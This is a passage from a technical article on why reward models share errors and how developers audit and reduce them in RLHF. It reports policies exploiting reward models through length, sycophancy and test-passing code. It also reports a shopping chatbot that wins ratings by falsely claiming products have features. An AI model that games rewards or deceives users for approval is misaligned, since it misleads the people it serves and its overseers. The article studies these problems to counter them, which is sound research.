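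$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e)=\mathrm{Var}(c)+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J},\qquad \mathbb{E}[D]=\frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u).$$

Disagreement depends only on $u$, the part of the error that averaging reduces. Consider two ensembles of five models, where each model's error has a variance of 1. In the first, the shared part accounts for 0.9 of that variance. The models rarely disagree ($D$ averages 0.08), but their mean error has a variance of 0.92. In the second, the errors have no shared part. The models disagree more ($D$ averages 0.8), but their mean error has a variance of only 0.2. Choosing the ensemble with less disagreement would therefore mean choosing the one whose mean error has the higher variance.

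Afrin and Shihab also prove that no other calculation on the scores can reveal the shared error. Take any function $h(y)$ that averages zero over the possible responses $y$ to a prompt. Now change the assumed quality from $q$ to $q+h$ and every model's error from $e_j$ to $e_j-h$. Each score is the sum of quality and error, apart from a constant for the prompt, so it stays exactly the same:

$$(q+h)+(e_j-h)=q+e_j.$$

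Suppose five reward models all score a contract summary that omits the penalty clause 1 point above the complete summary. The incomplete summary may be 1 point better, or it may be 1 point worse, with every model overrating it by 2 points relative to the complete one. The scores would be the same in either case, so a hundred more models that agreed would not help to choose between the two explanations. The argument resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that behaviour alone isn't enough to separate preferences from biases.

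The proof needs no assumption about the size or distribution of the errors. It doesn't rule out methods that make assumptions about the structure of the shared error. One such method, CARE (Zhao et al., 2026), models the hidden factors that influence several judges at once. The accuracy of its estimates depends on whether its assumptions are true.

Disagreement might still help developers decide which responses people should label next, but the evidence so far is limited. According to Afrin and Shihab, Gleave and Irving found in 2022 that choosing comparisons by ensemble disagreement worked no better than choosing them at random. Afrin and Shihab tried a similar approach with DPO in three pairs of training runs. Choosing prompts by disagreement raised the score from a separate reward model by 0.023 on average, with a 95% interval from −0.023 to 0.069. Three pairs are too few to tell whether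 the method helps.

### Measuring shared error from outside

Measuring shared error requires a source of information outside the ensemble, such as a program that checks answers or a reward model from another family. Suppose that this outside measure equals true quality plus its own error, $q+\eta$. Subtracting it from the ensemble's mean score leaves $\bar e-\eta$. If η is independent of the ensemble's errors, the variance of this difference is

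$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e-\eta)=\mathrm{Var}(\bar e)+\mathrm{Var}(\eta).$$

Noise in the outside measure therefore looks exactly like an error that all the models share, so an audit with one noisy measure will make the ensemble look worse than it is.

Afrin and Shihab's solution is to use two outside measures with errors $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$. For each response, the auditor calculates the ensemble's apparent error according to each measure, multiplies the two results and averages the products. If all the errors average zero and the outside errors are independent of each other and of the ensemble's, then

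$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\bar e-\eta_1)(\bar e-\eta_2)\big]=\mathrm{Var}(\bar e).$$

The products involving the outside errors average to zero, leaving only the variance the auditor wanted to estimate. In a simulation with a true value of 0.625, one measure with a noise variance of 1 gave an estimate of 1.626, while two such measures gave 0.623.

The independence requirement is hard to meet. If both outside measures overrate flattery by the same amount as the ensemble does, subtracting either one cancels the error, and the audit does not detect it. Afrin and Shihab recommend combining measures that work in different ways, such as an exact check and a separate reward model.

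#### Audits of real reward models

In their first audit, Afrin and Shihab tested panels drawn from five public reward models in three families. Two small language models generated up to 32 responses per prompt, and a reward model from a fourth family provided an outside measure of their quality. A panel of four models was equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. Compared with a single model, the panel overstated the quality of the response it chose by 33% less for one generator and 46% less for the other. The loss in quality relative to the best available response fell by only 10% and 16%.

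The estimate of 1.5 relies on a single outside measure, a weakness that the two-measure method is meant to fix. Independent noise in that measure would look like shared error and make the effective number too low, while errors that the outside model shared with the panel would make it too high.

A second audit used exact answers to grade-school mathematics problems, so it had a reliable measure of quality. The researchers compared six rules for combining all five models' scores, each choosing among 32 answers to 120 test problems:

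| Rule | Correct answers selected |
|---|---:|
| Best single model, chosen on other data | 7.5% |
| CARE | 9.2% |
| Mean | 10.0% |
| Lowest score | 10.8% |
| Mean minus penalty | 10.8% |
| Weights based on the models' error correlations | 10.8% |

No rule was reliably better than the mean. The difference between 10.0% and 10.8% is one problem out of 120. The ensemble beat the average single model by 2.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. At least one of the 32 answers was correct for about 37% of the problems, so even the best rules chose a wrong answer on most of the problems that had a correct one. The model that wrote the answers solved only 3% of problems per attempt, so a stronger model could give different results.

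The researchers also tried to turn the two-measure estimate into a guarantee about the selected answer. With 80 pairs of answers, the guarantee was valid in all 855 cases they checked, but it never ruled out any possible error. They estimate that a useful guarantee would require about 100,000 pairs.

It may also be hard to find two suitable measures for open-ended tasks. When the researchers compared two reward models from different families as outside measures, the models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. The researchers have therefore confirmed the two-measure correction only on simulated data.

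### The cost of cautious scoring

A penalty for disagreement can make rare errors much harder to exploit, but models also disagree about good answers that are unlike most of their training data. Suppose five models score an unusual answer 4, 4, 4, 1 and 2, its true quality is 3, and all five correctly score an ordinary answer 2.5. The unusual answer has the higher mean, 3 compared with 2.5. A penalty with γ = 0.5 lowers its score to 2.2, and its lowest score is 1, so using either the penalty or the lowest score would select the ordinary answer, which is worse.

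The same thing can happen to responses that mainly appeal to a minority, because datasets often contain few of them. Suppose developers fit each model to a different sample of comparisons, and the variance between models is inversely proportional to the number of comparisons for a type of response. If the variance is 0.01 for a common type with 10,000 comparisons, it is 1 for a rare type with 100. With γ = 0.5, the penalties are 0.005 and 0.5. A rare response would need an average score about 0.5 points higher to tie with a common one, which means about 62% of people would have to prefer it. More comparisons of the rare type would reduce this disadvantage.

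More data won't resolve the disagreement between reward models if they represent different people. If developers fit a separate model to each group and use the lowest score, much like MaxMin-RLHF, one group's mild dislike can rule out a reply that is better on average. Using the lowest score in this case treats a difference in preferences as if it were a risk of error.

Penalizing disagreement between the models also changes which errors the policy exploits. A response that every model overrates by 1 point can then beat one that a single model overrates by 10. In Coste and colleagues' experiments with noisy labels, the variance between models grew to about 2.5 times its starting value when the policy trained on the mean, but only to about 1.2 times with the penalty. The penalty kept the policy away from responses that divided the models, but we can't tell from the models' agreement whether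 the responses it chose instead were good or all five models overrated them.

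## Reducing errors that every rater or model shares

When every reward model overrates the same response, developers can't detect the mistake from the scores. Models of rater reliability don't help, because they estimate reliability from how well raters agree, and a KL limit only slows the policy's move towards the overrated responses. To correct a shared error, developers have to add information from elsewhere. They can decide that some feature of a response shouldn't count, show raters more information, check the answer, or ask people about the trained policy's responses.

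### Removing length from the score

Suppose that a reward model scores two replies, one of 100 words and one of 400, and adds 0.2 points for every 100 words:

| | 100-word reply | 400-word reply |
|---|---:|---:|
| Points for everything except length | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Points for length | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Original score | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Score without any points for length | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Score with a quarter of the length points removed | 1.65 | 1.8 |

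The original model scores the long reply 0.3 points higher, and removing the points for length reverses the order. The new order is better if people don't care about length. But if they value detail at 0.15 points per 100 words, only a quarter of the length points are bias, and the long reply should still score higher. In this example, the short reply is better only if more than half of the points for length are bias.

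Comparisons alone don't determine how much of the link between length and reward to remove. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) acknowledges that people often favour detailed answers and sometimes ask for them. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) treats part of this link as real, because longer answers can contain more information. It cites a finding that the link flattens beyond roughly 100 tokens (words or parts of words).

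*ODIN* (2024) removes length while fitting the reward model. The model has two outputs, $r_Q$ for quality and $r_L$ for length, which share all the layers below them. Training fits their sum to people's choices and also minimises

$$\big|\mathrm{corr}(r_Q,L)\big|-\mathrm{corr}(r_L,L),$$

where $L$ is the number of tokens in the response. This makes $r_L$ follow length and $r_Q$ uncorrelated with it. A further term keeps the weights of the two outputs at right angles. Developers then discard $r_L$ and train the policy on $r_Q$ alone.

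On conversations from the OpenAssistant dataset, the correlation between the quality score and length was only −0.03, while accuracy on held-out comparisons fell slightly, from 70.1% to 69.2%. Despite the low correlation, the corrected model still picked the longer response in about 73% of the test pairs, compared with 66% for people and 78% for an ordinary reward model. It agreed with people on 82.4% of the pairs in which they had chosen the longer response, but on only 45.4% of those in which they had chosen the shorter one. The bias may remain because the method measures correlation across responses to many prompts, whereas each comparison concerns two responses to the same prompt.

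Developers also need to know whether a reward model favors longer or shorter answers. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) found a correlation of 0.53 between length and reward in a standard model. But in mathematics, *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) found that ordinary reward models gave longer answers lower scores. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that some models trained on data selected to discourage verbosity preferred concise wrong answers to correct ones. A fixed penalty for length would worsen the bias in models that already favor short answers.

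### Training pairs that cancel out a feature

If 80% of chosen replies are longer than the rejected ones, a reward model can reach 80% accuracy by always picking the longer reply. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) makes this shortcut less useful by adding pairs that contain replies to other prompts. A reply to the given prompt is labelled better than a reply to another prompt, and two replies to other prompts are labelled a tie. For example, a long recipe and a short one would tie as answers to a question about tax law, which teaches the model that length has no value on its own.

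The researchers used the resulting reward model to choose the best of 64 replies. The chosen replies averaged 1,770 characters, compared with 2,992 for those chosen by an ordinary reward model. Their win rate against GPT-4, adjusted for length, was 63%, up from 41% with the ordinary model. But the new model's accuracy on the reasoning part of the RewardBench benchmark was lower, at 90.6% compared with 94.6%. The researchers suspect that superficial features matter less in mathematics and code, where developers can often use known answers instead.

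This method works best for features that are recognisable without the prompt, such as length or bold text, but sycophancy can often be recognised only with the prompt. A reply that says muscle turns into fat without exercise is sycophantic if the user has just claimed this, but merely irrelevant if the user asked about tax law. A tie between two irrelevant replies therefore does little to teach the model not to reward agreement.

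*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduces Crome, a method that starts from the features that should matter. A language model lists qualities such as accuracy and relevance, then rewrites answers to make one quality better or worse. The reward model trains on pairs made from these rewrites, along with the original comparisons and ties between answers to unrelated questions. Developers need a good list of relevant features, but they don't have to name the irrelevant ones.

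In one test with Bradley-Terry reward models, Crome was more accurate than RRM on safety questions (84.1% versus 73.1%) but less accurate on difficult chat questions (65.8% versus 69.2%). Rewriting an answer to make it clearer may also make it longer, and a language model asked to change only the style may accidentally change the content.

### Editing a finished reward model

Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, correct a reward model without retraining it. The last layer of such a model calculates the reward as $w\cdot h$, where $h$ is a list of numbers that represents the response and $w$ is a list of weights. The researchers collect pairs in which the model wrongly prefers a response that exploits some weakness to a sound one. They average the differences in $h$ and scale the result to length 1, which gives a direction $v$. For one direction, the edited weights are

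$$w_{\text{new}}=w-\alpha\,(w\cdot v)\,v.$$

The edit multiplies the average score gap in those pairs by $1-\alpha$. Suppose the exploitative responses originally score 0.5 points higher on average. With α = 1, the two kinds tie. With α = 1.25, the exploitative ones score 0.125 points lower, and with α = 2.5 they score 0.75 points lower. The researchers chose values between 1.1 and 2.5 for different models, so the exploitative responses in those pairs score lower on average after the edit. The edit can also lower the scores of good responses. For example, if the direction partly represents a confident tone, the edit may penalise justifiably confident answers.

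The researchers tested eight reward models on pairs of answers, including answers to legal and compliance questions. In one type of pair, the exploitative answer left out caveats that the sound answer included. On the targeted types of exploit, the models preferred the sound answer 62% of the time before the edit and 86% afterwards, averaged across models. (The paper's text gives a gain of 21 points.) On the other types, three of the eight models got worse, by less than 2 points each. The researchers didn't train a policy on the edited rewards, so it isn't clear how well the correction would survive optimisation.

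Correcting for known exploits may leave others untouched. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that fixing one bias redirects optimisation towards others. It cites an experiment in which a policy trained to exploit either length bias or sycophancy also showed more of the other.

Developers can correct several biases together, but each bias adds another setting to choose. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) adjusts the activity of selected neurons in the reward model to reduce five biases. With seven options for the number of neurons per bias, there were 16,807 possible combinations, and the researchers tried 100 of them.

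### Rating advice after seeing the outcome

Raters might not need correcting if they had better information. *RLHS* tests this by simulating what happens after someone follows an AI model's advice and then asking for a rating. In its main experiment, a chatbot advises shoppers. The chatbot can see a table of each product's features, but shoppers have to ask about them.

Suppose a shopper needs an 8K television and the cheapest suitable one costs $800. Buying it gives a utility of 1. Paying $1,000 for another suitable television gives 0.8, buying nothing gives 0, and buying a television without 8K gives −1. A false claim that a television has 8K may please the shopper during the conversation, but not once they learn what they bought.

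The researchers trained one version of the chatbot on ratings given immediately after the conversation. They trained another on ratings given after the simulated shopper had learned about the purchase. A larger language model played the shoppers and provided all the ratings. Then 200 people tried the two versions:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---:|---:|
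| People's rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| People's rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two versions almost equally before they knew the outcome, so more ratings of that kind would not have shown which was better. With the first version, they did worse on average than if they had bought nothing.

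Purchases suit this method because a table of features can be used to check whether the shopper got what they needed. It is much harder to simulate whether advice will repair a friendship. The researchers also acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough when consequences develop over many stages.

The simulator can introduce its own errors. If it wrongly predicts that a cheap battery will last for years, the chatbot can earn more reward by steering shoppers towards that battery. *RLHS* points out that the chatbot can't improve the simulated outcome by describing a product more favourably, because the outcome doesn't depend on what the chatbot claimed. But its claims still affect what the shopper buys.

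### Helping raters find mistakes

Raters can also get help from model-written critiques before they choose. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues trained language models to write critiques of summaries, which helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed. A critique of the contract summary that omits a penalty clause could point to the clause on page nine, which a rater can check in seconds.

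However, if all raters rely on the same assistant, they may all make its mistakes. In the earlier example, 101 independent raters were each right 60% of the time, and their majority was right about 98% of the time. If they all always follow an assistant that is right 90% of the time, each rater becomes much more accurate, but the majority is right only 90% of the time.

The assistant is more useful when raters already share an error. If only 20% of them would notice that a confident answer is false, the majority would almost always choose the wrong answer without help. An assistant that is right 90% of the time on such questions would correct most of those choices.

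An assistant trained to win raters' approval could mislead them, as the arguments in Wen and colleagues' reading task did. Critiques that quote the relevant passage are safer because raters can check them against the source, but a critic can still leave something out.

### Checking the answer directly

For some tasks, developers can avoid relying on approval. A program can test code, compare a mathematical answer with a known solution or check a formal proof. Nemotron-Cascade switched to such checks for mathematics because its reward model judged the answers less reliably. Developers can also compare factual claims with a reliable record, such as the product table in *RLHS*. A false claim about 8K would then lose reward even if every shopper believed it.

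The check has to cover what matters. If a program gives the wrong output for 10% of inputs, ten random tests have a 65% chance of exposing it, and 50 tests have a 99.5% chance. But if the tests stay the same throughout training, the policy may learn to write programs that pass them and fail elsewhere. The reward in Wen and colleagues' programming task had this weakness because it covered only the two simplest tests. Similarly, a proof checker can confirm that a proof is valid but not that the formal statement means what the user intended.

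### Written rubrics

For answers that no program can check, developers can write a rubric, a list of criteria for a person or language model to apply. A rubric can direct raters' attention to things they would otherwise miss. Suppose a rubric gives a contract summary one point each for naming the parties, stating the price, giving the end date and using plain language. A summary that omits the penalty clause can still get full marks. Adding a criterion for penalties fixes this if the grader can see that clause in the contract.

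Crome offers some evidence that explicit criteria can make reward models less sensitive to style. Srivastava and colleagues tested reward models on answers altered in 23 ways that preserved their meaning, for example by paraphrasing or adding irrelevant text. With one language model as the base, Crome did better on 21 of the 23 alterations.

In another test, Crome and RRM each selected a response from several candidates, and GPT-4 compared their choices. With four candidates, GPT-4 preferred Crome's choice 28% of the time and RRM's 14% of the time. With 32 candidates, the figures were 45% and 22%. The gap grew mainly because there were fewer ties. Crome won about two-thirds of the decided comparisons in both cases, so the results don't clearly show that its advantage grows with more optimisation. Language models wrote the training pairs and judged the responses, so an error they shared could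 have looked like an improvement. Crome used its criteria to create training data, rather than having a grader apply a rubric during policy training.

Rubrics can also introduce errors. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, the grading instructions for social harmony rewarded replies that avoided corrections. Even a sound criterion can fail if graders can't apply it reliably. Rentschler and Roberts's graders only had to judge whether an answer was correct, but they still rewarded wrong solutions.

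The legal answers in *HARVE* suggest how the two problems can combine. Some of the exploitative answers rely on fake or unsupported authority. A rubric that requires only that an answer cite authority would reward an invented case. Requiring that the case exist would help only if the grader looks it up.

### Collecting new labels as the policy changes

New human comparisons can reveal errors that were too rare to matter in the original data. Suppose that 0.1% of the reference policy's replies begin with a stock phrase, which the reward model overrates. In 10,000 comparisons, only about 20 would pair a reply that has the phrase with one that doesn't. If training then raises the phrase's share to 60% of replies, 1,000 new comparisons would include about 480 such pairs. If people choose the reply without the phrase in 80% of them, and the replies are otherwise similar, the refitted reward model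 will score a reply about 1.4 points lower if it has the phrase.

Developers have to collect these comparisons while some new replies still lack the phrase, or include replies from an earlier policy. Comparing replies that all contain the phrase doesn't measure its value.

*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) proposes adding adversarial examples to the reward model's training data, instead of waiting for the policy to exploit the reward model's weaknesses. In the paper's experiments, this made reward models harder to exploit and improved the results of RLHF. Finding adversarial examples still requires a way to establish which high-scoring responses are bad.

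New raters can't correct a bias they share with the old ones. If 73% of the original raters and 73% of the new raters choose the contract summary without the penalty clause, the refitted model will again score it 1 point higher. *ODIN* notes that repeated collection is expensive and depends on controlling such biases. The new raters may do worse than the original raters, because the policy has since learned to make its mistakes more convincing.

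### What developers need to know in advance

The methods differ in how much developers must already know about the error:

| Method | What developers need |
|---|---|
| Separate outputs for length and quality | A way to measure length, and a reason to think it shouldn't count |
| Ties between replies to other prompts | A bias that is recognisable without the original prompt |
| Rewriting answers to change one quality | A list of the qualities that matter, and a reliable way to change them |
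| Editing the last layer | Examples in which the reward model prefers a bad response |
| Ratings after the outcome | Real outcomes, or a simulator that predicts them well |
| Critiques and fact-checks | An assistant that catches errors the raters miss |
| Tests, proofs and factual records | A correct standard that covers the task |
| Rubrics | The right criteria, and a grader who can apply them |
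| New labels | Raters who recognise the error when it appears |

Developers can use the two-measure audit to estimate how much shared error remains, but it doesn't identify its cause. If they don't know that contract summaries omit penalties, they can't write a criterion for penalties or collect examples to edit the reward model. They could still find the omission by comparing every term in the contract with the summary, or by asking new raters who have time to read all nine pages.
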